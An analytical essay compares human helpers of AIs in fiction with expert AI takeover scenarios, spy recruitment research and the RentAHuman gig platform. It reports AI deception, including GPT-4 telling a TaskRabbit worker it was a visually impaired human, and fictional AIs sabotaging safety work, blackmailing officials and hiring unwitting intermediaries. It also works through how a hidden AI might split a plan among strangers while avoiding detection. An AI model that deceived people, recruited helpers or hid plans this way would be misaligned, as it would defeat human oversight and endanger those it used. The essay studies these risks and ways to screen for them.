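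Finch had the better case, given what he knew that night. He had no forecast to examine, no clear instruction and at least one alternative to killing. Refusing would have been much harder to defend if the Machine had explained its prediction and shown that nothing else would work.

### What makes serving an AI wrong

Three principles could explain what is wrong with working for Samaritan, and each treats the Machine's team differently.

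| Service is wrong because of | The Machine's team | Samaritan's operatives |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's aims | Mostly cleared | Condemned |
| The AI's lack of accountability | Condemned | Condemned |
| The servant's surrender of judgment | Finch cleared, Root often condemned | Most condemned, Claire partly cleared |

The clearest difference between the two teams is in their aims, if those include what each AI will do to achieve them. Samaritan wants to make humanity work as efficiently as possible, not to exterminate or enslave it, which sounds decent in general terms. Claire's school is part of the plan. But Samaritan kills people who get in the way. In one case it gets a mentally unstable man fired so that he will go on a killing spree and its real target will look like an accidental victim. The Machine tells Samaritan that it was built with "a moral code", and mostly acts like it. But if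 McCourt's number was an order to kill, the two AIs differ only in degree.

Neither team is accountable, which is reason enough to condemn both, and Vigilance is right about this whatever its methods. No voter or court can correct either AI, and hardly anyone knows that they exist. The Machine may even have less formal legitimacy, since a senator approves Samaritan, while the Machine keeps sending out numbers after the government thinks it has been shut down. If the government has the right to control the Machine, then it is a rogue AI and Finch, Reese and Root are its collaborators. Their team answers to nobody when it kidnaps a congressman or steals a Secret Service agent's identity.

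Accountability alone still cannot settle the matter. Helping Samaritan murder people would have been wrong even if Congress had openly approved all of Samaritan's plans. Saving a stranger from a murderer is usually right, even if the tip came from a computer that should have been switched off. A benevolent AI's helpers are complicit only in the particular wrongs it commits, such as whatever happened to the worker who looked inside the box.

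The third principle, surrender of judgment, distinguishes between individuals better than between teams. By this standard, Root is wrong when she acts without asking why, and Shaw's argument for trusting the Machine about McCourt is flawed. Claire comes off better than she deserves, because she considers what Samaritan is doing and still picks the wrong side. Greer also thinks carefully, once, and then leaves all later decisions to Samaritan.

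It can be sensible to follow an AI's directions without question in a gunfight, when the AI can see through every camera in the building and tell its operative where to aim. Whom to kill is a different kind of decision, as the fifth season shows. After an attack forces the team to rebuild the Machine, it loses its sense of time, mistakes its memories of their violence for current events, and sends an assassin after Reese. The assassin trusts the Machine, as Shaw had recommended in McCourt's case.

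The AIs' aims therefore explain why Samaritan's operatives are worse, but people who serve a good AI still need their own judgment to protect them when it makes a mistake. The Machine seems to accept this near the end. It could imitate Finch's voice to release the virus that will destroy both AIs, but it leaves the decision to him. In the finale it is less scrupulous and tricks Finch onto the wrong roof so that Reese, who has agreed to the plan, can die in his place.

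## Espionage recruitment motives tested on the fictional collaborators

Greer, the former spy who brings Samaritan to power, bribes a congressman with stock tips and gives Peter Collier a cause to fight for. These methods appeal to the first two of the traditional motives for spying, known as MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego.

### Where MICE comes from

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) says the list seems to have first appeared in a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. ChinaFile credits the FBI instead. Charney and Irvin regard the list as conventional wisdom with no scientific research behind it.

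Someone motivated by money may be greedy or need to pay a relative's medical bills, and ideology can be any shared belief about how the world should be. Coercion usually means blackmail. Levchenko used "ego" to mean the desire for challenge and adventure, but the term now covers almost anything that makes people feel important.

These categories overlap badly. Charney and Irvin think that everything except coercion might come under ego. The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million, supports them. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, quotes him as saying that he wanted the money because "it said Rick Ames was not a failure."

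### Burkett's alternative

In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Randy Burkett argues that MICE has outlived its usefulness. Under MICE, case officers, who recruit and manage spies, learn to look for weaknesses and use them for control. An officer who wrongly assumes that a committed agent only wants money may treat the agent like hired help and get worse information. The CIA's wartime predecessor told its recruiters, in capital letters, not to try to buy people.

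Burkett's main example is Ames, who went to the Soviet embassy in 1985 to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin of the KGB paid him, told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and asked who could expose him. Ames had come for the money, but money does not explain why he responded by writing down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

In place of MICE, Burkett proposes RASCLS, which stands for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

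- Reciprocation is the feeling that one should return a favor. The CIA's George Kisevalter helped Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer spying for him in Vienna, to look good at his job.
- Authority makes people comply with those who seem to have power or expertise. A case officer may hint that the US government stands behind the relationship.
- Scarcity makes an opportunity seem more valuable because it may not last, as when an officer says that superiors will end the relationship without proof of its worth.
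- Commitment and consistency lead people to act in line with what they have already said or done. Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory will find it easier to hand over a secret.
- Liking makes people say yes to those they feel close to. Kisevalter reminded Popov of his older brother.
- Social proof is the habit of judging what is right by what others do. An officer may reassure a nervous agent by recalling people who made the same choice.

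RASCLS adds to MICE but can't replace it, because RASCLS describes how a recruiter gets a person to agree, not what that person wants. Popov may have loved Kisevalter like a brother, but he also had a wife and a mistress to support. The evidence for RASCLS is also less direct than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's principles come from research on everyday requests, and Burkett applies them to famous spies after the fact. At least one of the six principles is easy to find in almost any friendship.

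### Eleven characters classified

Researchers at PERSEREC, a Pentagon research center, have added three motives that in effect subdivide ego: disgruntlement, ingratiation (the wish to please someone), and thrills or self-importance. The table below uses these labels where they help. Its entries are interpretations and describe each character at the time of recruitment.

| Character | Main motive | Secondary motive | Principle of influence |
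|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Forbin | Coercion | None | None, only a threat |
| Cypher | Money, in the form of comfort | Ego (disgruntlement) | Reciprocation, weakly |
| Gaius Baltar, at the mainframe | Ego (ingratiation) | Ego (professional success) | Liking |
| Caleb Smith | Ideology | Ego (ingratiation) | Liking |
| Brian Gragg | Ego (self-importance) | Money | Scarcity |
| Charles Mosely | Coercion | His son's welfare | Reciprocation |
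| Anji Anderson | Ego (disgruntlement) | Money | Reciprocation |
| Roger McCourt | Money | Ideology | Reciprocation |
| Root | Ideology | Ego (being chosen) | Authority |
| John Greer | Ideology | Ego (disgruntlement) | None, since he seeks out Samaritan |
| Claire Mahoney | Ego (challenge) | Ideology | Commitment and consistency |

Cypher fits the money category because he asks for what money buys, although he also wants to be important. Agent Smith gives him a steak dinner, and Burkett mentions that CIA trainees learn always to bring their agents food and drink, but Cypher would probably have betrayed Morpheus without the meal.

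Caleb is the hardest to place. The table puts ideology first because Nathan's recordings horrified him, but his main motive is ingratiation if his attraction to Ava moved him most. Baltar's entry explains only why he broke the law for his lover, because he did not know he was helping the Cylons.

Mosely hesitated until he was threatened with prison, so reciprocation alone doesn't explain his recruitment. His gratitude for his son's rescue came later, though it probably does more than the threat to keep him loyal. Claire starts because she loves puzzles, which is close to what Levchenko meant by ego, and each clue she solves makes it harder for her to stop. By the time she tries to recruit Finch, she believes in Samaritan's work, so ideology would come first in an entry for that episode.

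### How real spies compare

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015 and identified each person's only or strongest motive. The next table combines her figures under the four MICE headings. Ideology includes loyalty to another country, and ego includes disgruntlement, ingratiation, thrills and recognition.

| Main motive | All 209 Americans | The 67 who began in 1990 or later | The eleven characters |
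|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 (49%) | 25 (37%) | 2 |
| Ideology | 52 (25%) | 24 (36%) | 3 |
| Coercion | 5 (2%) | 0 | 2 |
| Ego | 50 (24%) | 18 (27%) | 4 |

The eleven characters are not a random sample, so only large differences mean much. Herbig's figures are also limited because they cover only people who came to the authorities' attention, and her coders worked from published sources, which sometimes contained only the spy's own excuses. But caught spies have good reason to plead coercion, so the low figure for coercion is more convincing.

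Fiction writers seem to favor coercion, and Rachel Holloman in *Eagle Eye* is another example. This may be partly because audiences can sympathize with a person under threat. Colossus and ARIIA can also make far worse threats than most blackmailers. But the stories match Burkett's account of how coerced agents behave. He says they are often resentful, do just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on their handlers, which is a fair description of Forbin.

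Coercion may be more common outside the United States. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports on a Swedish study of 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024. More than half received money, and recruiters forced some of the others, often with threats. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, says there are many cases of forced cooperation in Ukraine.

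The characters care much less about money than real spies do, perhaps because selling out humanity for cash looks petty on screen. Real spies often get very little, and 68 percent of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later were paid nothing. Across all three of Herbig's periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything.

Volunteers are also rarer in these stories than in Herbig's data, where 60 percent of the most recent group offered their services. Greer and Root volunteer, but a machine or its agents approach most of the others. Of those in Herbig's group who were recruited instead, 40 percent came in through family or friends. In an earlier case, Navy seaman Michael Walker testified that he joined his father's spy ring in 1983 "for the money and to please my father." The closest parallel in the novels is Jenna Fossen, who brings her father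 into the Darknet. If real spies are a guide, an AI could find some helpers without persuading anyone, and those helpers could recruit others.

### People with no motive to classify

Avogadro's employees fit none of the four MICE motives. They move servers because a manager seems to have asked them to, and they only want to do their jobs. MICE explains why someone agrees to serve a secret employer, which these employees never do. RASCLS fits them better because it includes authority, which ELOPe's forged messages rely on.

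A person can be wrong about whom they work for and still have an ordinary motive. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to a friend, Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for his gambling trips to Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo sent it to China. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money, ingratiation and hope of recognition. These would have been the same if Kuo had told the truth. bb.lv's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026) quotes one of the Swedish researchers as saying that some spies used for single tasks do not know whom they inform but often work for money.

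Collier is more like Bergersen than like the office workers, because he knowingly joins a secret organization for ideological reasons and is wrong about who is behind it.

### Whether an AI would recruit like a case officer

Burkett divides recruitment into six steps: spotting a useful person, assessing them, building a relationship with them, recruiting them, training and handling them, and handing them to another officer or ending contact. Fictional AIs follow much of this sequence. The Daemon uses Sobol's games to spot and assess players, and Samaritan builds a relationship with Claire through a chain of clues and later gives her tasks. Ava skips the first step because Nathan has already chosen Caleb for her.

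The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, thinks AI can now help with every phase of recruitment. Its paper *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) opens with a story, written by a language model, about an intelligence officer in 2028. Her AI system notices a frustrated foreign researcher and, with her approval, starts an anonymous conversation with him on a message board. After a week he is willing to continue, and she takes over and meets him in person. The AI does most of the searching and early talking, but she makes the important decisions.

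SCSP gives two different accounts of why the human is necessary. It first says that building enough trust to make someone betray their country is something "an algorithm cannot perform." A few pages later, it imagines an AI that reads a target's emotions, keeps up a friendship for months and seems an unusually understanding ally. If the second account is right, the human is there to take responsibility rather than to win trust, and a rogue AI could do without one.

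Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, is more consistent in *Espionage in Our AI Future*. He says AI already rivals human persuaders in "specific, bounded settings" and suggests that officers use it to tailor what they say to each agent. However, one of the studies he cites for tailoring is the GPT-4 debate experiment, which Salvi and colleagues have since corrected. Neither Mulligan nor SCSP describes an AI that has recruited a spy. SCSP relies on workshops and public sources, and Mulligan writes mainly about what officers should do.

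The most obvious difference between an AI and a case officer is scale. SCSP expects one system to manage hundreds of developing relationships at once, which no officer could do. But each approach also creates a possible witness. If, hypothetically, one person in 500 would agree to spy and one in 100 would report the contact, a machine that approached 500 people would gain one recruit on average, and the chance that nobody reported it would be less than 1 percent. Such reports would not matter to Colossus, which rules openly, but they could be fatal to an AI in hiding.

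An AI can't be arrested, but it still runs some risk because its owners may be able to shut it down. A case officer who is caught may just be sent home. The agent is in the most danger, whether the handler is an AI or a human. Mulligan says that prison is the gentlest outcome for an exposed agent. Burkett wants the agent to see the officer as a comrade he can trust with his life, and SCSP warns that people who learned they had taken such risks for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Root would feel the opposite, because the Machine's being a machine is the reason she serves it.

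An AI also has no nationality to share with a recruit, so it would lack an important appeal. More than a third of Herbig's most recent group acted mainly from loyalty to another country or cause. A fictional AI can get around this by borrowing a human cause, as Samaritan's side does with Vigilance, or by becoming the cause itself, as Samaritan does for Greer. Either approach might fail with the people whose help would be most useful. Mulligan notes that many AI developers are uneasy about their work, and that some regard competition with China as trivial beside the danger of AI itself. An escaped AI that was honest about what it was would have trouble recruiting them.

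SCSP also worries that an AI would exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love, which it thinks an ethical officer would refuse to do. Claire's recruitment after her parents' deaths fits the first, and Ava may fit the second. But Charney and Irvin describe East German agents who did the latter, starting romances with lonely secretaries in West German organizations. An AI without scruples would therefore differ from a careful intelligence service but not from every human recruiter.

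Mulligan argues that as machines become more persuasive, people should put less trust in anything they hear outside a face-to-face meeting. He also expects passing messages by hand to keep working if an AI escapes control and compromises phones and e-mail. Forbin and Markham rely on something similar when they plot in the bedroom. If people become this cautious, an AI may need a human recruiter like Greer, who can meet a senator in person, before it can recruit anyone else.

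## Paid helpers who do not know their employer, in fiction and in expert scenarios

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute recruits through a former American officer called Armitage, who meets people on its behalf as Greer does for Samaritan. The thieves he hires at first think he is their employer. This makes them unwitting intermediaries, people who perform a step in an AI's plan without knowing the plan, the employer or both.

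### How Wintermute hires a crew

Wintermute is half of a larger AI and has a built-in need to merge with the other half. The merger is illegal and requires a person to say a password at a terminal in the owners' villa on a space station, so Wintermute needs people who can break in.

One of them is Case, a hacker who once stole from an employer. The employer took revenge by damaging Case's nervous system so that he could no longer connect his mind to cyberspace, the shared virtual world where hackers work. Armitage has a clinic in Japan repair the damage, then tells Case that his blood contains 15 sacs of poison. According to SuperSummary's *Neuromancer*, the poison will undo the cure unless Case obeys Armitage and receives an enzyme at the end of the job.

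Armitage has already given Case most of his reward. Employers who do this usually have to worry that the worker will leave, but Case will lose the reward if Armitage does nothing.

Molly, the crew's fighter, says she knew nothing about the poison and works out of "professional pride". She has seen the list of things they must steal, but only once. She and Case investigate Armitage and discover he is really Willis Corto, the only survivor of a failed raid on the Soviet Union. Wintermute found Corto after a breakdown and built the Armitage personality over his own. Armitage is closer to a tool than to a collaborator, because the AI created the personality that makes his decisions.

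Armitage is also a poor choice of manager. His new personality collapses during the break-in, and Wintermute kills him. Peter Riviera, an illusionist in the crew, changes sides. The plan succeeds only because Case and Molly keep going and persuade a member of the family that owns Wintermute to say the password.

### The charge against Case

Before the break-in, three agents of the Turing police arrest Case in his hotel room. The agency regulates AIs and, according to SuperSummary, requires each one to have limits and an emergency kill switch. LitCharts' *Neuromancer* quotes the charge, "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence." Case says that Armitage did the planning and that he himself knew nothing. Michèle, one of the agents, tells him he could be a pawn in the trial of an AI in Switzerland or face charges in America over a raid on the media company Sense/Net, which set off a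 riot that killed fourteen people.

The charge does not require Wintermute to have harmed anyone. The Turing law makes strengthening an AI an offense in itself, whereas Lepora and Goodin start from a wrong that someone else commits and ask how much the helper contributed. Real laws treat some dangerous goods this way, for example by punishing people who sell explosives without a license even if nobody sets them off. That is sensible if a freed AI might be impossible to stop, because there may be no court left to try its helpers afterward. The Swiss trial would also avoid the problem in ELOPe's case, where there are innocent agents but no guilty principal, because the AI itself would be a defendant.

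Case is less clearly guilty as charged. A conspirator ordinarily has to know what he is agreeing to do, and when Case takes the job he does not know that an AI is behind it. The Sense/Net raid makes him a thief, and perhaps answerable for the deaths, but he joins it without knowing what Wintermute is. By the time of his arrest he knows much more than he admits, and he gives himself away by using Armitage's real name. But he is already under threat from the poison when he learns about the AI, so he never helps an AI both knowingly and freely.

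The arrest weakens this excuse. Duress requires that a person have no better option, and Case could have asked the police for a doctor. He does go with them, but on the way Wintermute attacks the agents with a small aircraft and a gardening robot, killing at least two, and Case gets away and returns to the job. His lawyer could argue that the killings showed how little the police could do to protect him. A prosecutor could reply that he never seemed to want protection. He is unmoved when Michèle tells him he has "no care for your species" and compares his work to a pact with a demon.

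No court decides the matter. According to LitCharts' *Turing Police*, the merged AI erases the agency's records and all records of the crew's crimes.

### One pair of hands

Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the AI-box games, described a takeover scenario that depends on a paid stranger in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on catastrophic risks. His AI thinks extremely fast and can design tiny machines but cannot build the first ones. It orders what it needs from laboratories by e-mail, then finds someone online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into receiving the packages and carrying out one simple step. The whole process takes about a week, after which the AI has its own machines and no longer needs human help.

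Yudkowsky admits that he made the scenario up and that a real AI might think of something better. He also says that an AI would choose another path if one were blocked. So although the plan needs a helper, it doesn't depend on any particular person, and someone who refused would probably only delay it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these worries to a wide audience, repeats the scenario and credits it to Yudkowsky. Bostrom's own outline of a takeover includes a period when the AI prepares in secret. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it may have to persuade them to connect it, so its first helpers could be people who know they are dealing with an AI.

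People have a longer role in the Sable story, the middle part of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). After escaping from its company, the AI Sable still needs people to keep industry running until robots can replace them.

### The officials of AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes hardly any paid strangers. The AI's main helpers are executives and officials who think they are using it for their own ends.

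In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on a system named Agent-4 for most of its research. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials better advice than any human could, quietly brokers favors between them, and gains more freedom to act each time things go well. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail a stubborn official if it were sure it wouldn't get caught. According to a summary of the scenario, its task is easy because the humans wanted the rollout anyway. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone.

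The forecasters avoid claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and they think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the early votes, when the AI's supporters have commercial and military reasons of their own. It is less believable for the later stages, because a typical lobbyist does not advise nearly every senior official for hours a day.

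The officials know that they are dealing with an AI, but not what it is trying to do. They have less excuse than Case had at the start, because researchers have clearly warned them. Their votes also matter far more than any one crewman's presence over Dresden did, since the vote would have been tied if one of the six had switched sides. The scenario's second ending, in which humans stay in control, branches off at this vote.

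Writing from 2026 describes paid strangers working on a smaller scale. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe several short scenarios based on real job ads. In one, an automated system hires one worker to create verified accounts and another to pose as their owner in professional settings. The two never meet and need not know about each other. In another scenario, workers phone organizations with a script and pass on the answers, thinking they are doing harmless research. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents can already commit physical crimes through hired "taskers".

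| Scenario | Who helps | In return for what | What they know | Does the plan fail without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neuromancer* | A hired crew | A cure, money and an antidote | At first, neither the plan nor the employer | Yes, because a person must say the password |
| Yudkowsky, repeated by Bostrom | One person found online | Pay, relief from a threat, or nothing but a story | Not the purpose | Only until the AI finds someone else or another route |
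| Bostrom's own outline | The AI's keepers | Whatever persuades them | That it is an AI | Yes, if it has no other way onto the internet |
| AI 2027 | Executives and officials | Profit, good advice and a lead over China | That it is an AI, but not its aim | Yes at first, no once there are enough robots |
| Mehta and Deshkumar | Gig workers | Small fees | Only their own task | Yes, but each worker is easy to replace |

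### How long an AI would need people

Nearly all these plans make people unnecessary in the end, so it matters how long that would take. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about delivery robots and self-driving cars, about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

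Cotra and Lee agree that an AI could sustain itself much sooner if it had people to do what robots cannot. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. She thinks a few thousand might be enough to support an AI civilization with millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine breaks and someone else has to climb the telephone pole. He also doubts that people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

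The disagreement about numbers affects what kind of helper an AI could rely on. A few thousand workers might conceivably serve an AI without knowing it if it hid behind a front like Armitage, but tens of millions could not. If Lee is right, unwitting helpers could still give a hostile AI a start, but to outlive its makers it would have to rule openly, as Colossus does, or keep the public's support for many years.

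### Splitting a plan among strangers

The case for worrying about such helpers rests on four premises:

1. An AI can divide its plan into steps small enough to give to strangers.
2. Each step looks harmless on its own.
3. Someone will do each step for the pay on offer.
4. Nobody sees enough of the steps to recognize the plan.

If all four premises are true, people could carry out a plan that none of them would have agreed to. The second premise fails for some plans, since the break-in at the villa would not have looked like honest work however it was divided. The premise fits Yudkowsky's scenario much better, because receiving a package is ordinary.

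One objection is that somebody will get suspicious. Dividing the work reduces what each worker can notice, but it also adds workers who might notice something. Suppose one person doing the whole job would have a 50 percent chance of reporting it. If 20 people each do a part and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report drops to 18 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it rises to 64 percent. Dividing a plan therefore lowers the risk of a report only when each part looks much more innocent than the whole.

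Helpers who become suspicious also do not always report it, as an early test of GPT-4 showed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the model describes how outside testers had GPT-4 ask a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

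The TaskRabbit case involved one worker and one trivial task, and GPT-4 was not acting on its own, because a tester suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. But the worker guessed that he was dealing with an AI, asked, and helped anyway. He could check only by asking the party he suspected. The Arup employee made the mistake of checking the same way, but a worker who takes an odd job from a stranger rarely has a headquarters to call for confirmation.

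Workers are also unreliable. If a plan has ten steps and each worker has a 90 percent chance of doing the job properly, the plan has only a 35 percent chance of success. An AI with money could hire three people for every step, which would raise the chance of success to 99 percent if their failures were independent. But each extra worker is another possible witness, so an AI in hiding would have to weigh the plan's reliability against the risk of discovery.

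### RentAHuman

Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people directly, on February 1, 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The site, whose homepage reads "AI needs your body," lets people list their skills and hourly rates and pays them in cryptocurrency.

The site's size is easy to exaggerate. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. But when Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public job ad on February 20, they found only 303. The homepage showed a count of 12,049, which matched the number of workers those 303 ads could accept, since a single ad may recruit 500 people to follow the same social media account. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions more than 11,000 job ads, which may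 be the same kind of count.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. Of the 303 ads, 99 came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. But a person can write a program that posts ads, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat the evidence for AIs acting on their own as only suggestive. The workers are in a worse position to judge, because the site labeled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 ads, including all 99 from the software channels.

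According to JURIST, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Workers on RentAHuman see only the paperwork, so they might not notice either.

Many of the tasks are harmless. Semafor's examples include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. An agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. Others were stranger, or looked like fraud:

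| Task | Pay | Applications | Should a worker be suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a glacier, with location data | $10 | Not given | No |
| Design a body for a robot, from an ad that reads "I need a body" | $90 | 31 | Not of a crime |
| Create e-mail and phone accounts in bulk | $12–15 per account | 87 | Yes |
| Open verified accounts on a financial platform | $150 | 35 | Yes |
| Help with one-time login codes | $60 | 79 | Yes |
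| Impersonate a software engineer in interviews and meetings | $60 an hour | 72, for a related ad | Yes, since the ad demands discretion |

The typical ad drew 29 applications, so the shady ones drew at least as many as the rest. This is good evidence for the third premise. It also suggests that a plan could still work if the second sometimes fails, because an AI does not need every step to look innocent if enough people apply for the steps that plainly do not.

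However, employers formally filled hardly any of the available positions. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8 percent in one place, but their raw counts imply about 2.4 percent. Employers may also be cheating. One of the two researchers applied for a job by following an Instagram page as the ad asked, sent proof, and never heard back. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing either. The employers on this site may have been less reliable than the workers. A rogue AI with stolen money could easily be a more reliable employer by paying promptly.

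The company also expects to improve through live trials, including a laundromat that an AI manages. According to its profile on the site of the investor Y Combinator, it is using the trials to learn how agents hire people, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. Both honest and dishonest businesses would need these skills.

### Payment trails

Paying for help leaves a record, which is how the Turing police find Case. Wintermute paid the clinic in Japan with valuable technology instead of cash. According to William Gibson Wiki, the clinic's owner drew attention by applying for seven basic patents and suddenly controlling three medical research companies. The agents followed the crew to America, lost them, and found them again as they left for Istanbul. They learned what the crew had stolen by asking Sense/Net to check its inventory.

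In the novel, the trail begins with a very large payment to a single supplier. A $25 fee is much harder to notice, but small payments made through one marketplace are easy to link. Each worker on RentAHuman sees one ad, while the site's operators can see every ad from the same account, the wallet that pays for them and the address where the results go. The fourth premise therefore applies to the workers but not to the company that connects them. An AI could spread its jobs over several accounts and sites, but it would have to set up each account without attracting attention.

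Investigators also have to follow the trail soon enough to stop the plan. In Neuromancer, the Turing police identify the right AI and the right hacker, but Wintermute still gets its merger. A bank can recall a payment to a fraudster, but investigators who trace a delivery after it is finished may learn only which helper was deceived.

It is also unclear who could be prosecuted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf, and suggests that both the AI and its human user might count as agents passing tasks down a chain. That could help prosecutors when the user is a criminal, but much less when the AI is acting against its user's wishes, because the chain then ends at the AI, which courts cannot punish.

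### Screening the job ads

The operators of a marketplace could also check ads before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts, contact through outside messaging apps, and very low pay for very large numbers of workers. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 ads, only one of them wrongly. Nobody was applying such rules on the site at the time.

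The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labeling the ads, then tested them on the same ads, so a good score was almost guaranteed. Their six types of abuse also add up to only 35 ads, so it is unclear whether about 12 or 17 percent of the ads were abusive. Both figures are lower than the roughly 30 percent that earlier researchers found on Freelancer.com, a job site where people hire people.

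A bigger weakness is that the rules mainly catch clumsy fraud. One ad, from an account called Clawdia, asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The item might have been a birthday present, but the courier who carries a radio modem to an AI's servers would answer a very similar ad, and none of the seven rules forbids deliveries. Screening works best on tasks that a sensible worker would already refuse, while the second premise is about tasks that such a worker would accept.

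A more useful check might be for the site to say truthfully whether software posted an ad. That would not reveal the plan, but the worker would know to ask who was behind the ad. People might not care much, since many of those who signed up did so because the employers were AIs.

### Single-use saboteurs

Russian services have hired strangers for much more harmful tasks than delivering a parcel. Lithuanian prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind a fire at an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024, and that a Ukrainian teenager had planted the device that started it after being promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Recruiters often use such people once and make little effort to protect them.

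These saboteurs do the work even though they know it is a crime, so the second premise is false in their case. They often do not know who is paying them or why, which affects how much they are to blame. A teenager who burns a shop for money is fully responsible for the fire, apart from any allowance for age, but he may not share the blame for a campaign to frighten countries that support Ukraine if he had no reason to suspect one. Once several such fires have been in the news, it is harder not to suspect a campaign.

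Another case helps show how reliable these recruits are. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. A small-time drug dealer had arranged the attack for the Russian mercenary organization Wagner Group, using an acquaintance to find people to carry it out. His Wagner contact then complained that he had acted too soon and without approval, and refused to pay him in full. The police caught the dealer and several of the others.

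A human intelligence service can tolerate this kind of waste. It loses a recruit it never meant to use again, its officers are safe in Russia, and a badly timed fire still does damage. An AI in hiding could not be so careless, because one recruit who acted early might expose it before it was ready. The known cases come mostly from arrests, so less is known about recruits who got away.

The dealer knew that he was working for Wagner, but he communicated with the group through a Telegram account called Privet Bot ("privet" is Russian for "hi"). The account advised him to watch *The Americans*, a television series about Soviet spies, and use it as a manual. He would have found it hard to prove that a person was writing the messages.

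## Whether fiction shaped expert scenario writing

Wagner's use of *The Americans* as a manual was an open attempt to shape a real operation with fiction. It is harder to show that novels and films shaped expert takeover scenarios, although both contain hired strangers, threatened officials and people who trust an AI too much. The claim of influence has four premises:

1. The stories came first.
2. The scenario writers knew them.
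3. The scenarios share features with the stories that other sources do not explain.
4. The writers say they borrowed from the stories, or would have written something different without them.

There is good evidence that H. G. Wells influenced the physicist Leo Szilard, but much less that fiction shaped experts' AI takeover scenarios. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), about thirty years before anyone built one. Szilard said the book had made a very great impression on him, and he remembered it in 1933 when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms.

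### A novelist among the scenario writers

The best-documented link between fiction and expert scenarios is Karl von Wendt, a German author who has written both. He has published more than 50 books as Karl Olsberg, which he gives as his pen name on the forum LessWrong. The first, *Das System* (2007), is a thriller about an out-of-control AI and became a national bestseller. In 2022 he joined AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers work on research projects, and in 2023 he led a team there that wrote stories about how AI could go wrong. The team's second story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (2023), by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, is about a popular AI assistant whose makers gradually become figureheads.

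The first two premises are therefore true in this case, but the fourth seems false for the story's content. Von Wendt writes that in 2007 he had "no idea how an AI could really get out of control" and calls his first novel highly speculative. The central idea of *A Friendly Face*, that training can leave an AI with a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In the story, the safety team explains it to a manager. Von Wendt's experience as a novelist probably helped mainly with scenes and dialogue.

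Scenario writing seems to have changed von Wendt's fiction more than the reverse. He says that Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of AI 2027, "heavily influenced" his work and changed how he looks at AI. After his first camp, von Wendt wrote another novel, *Virtua*, which he called probably his most realistic one about AI.

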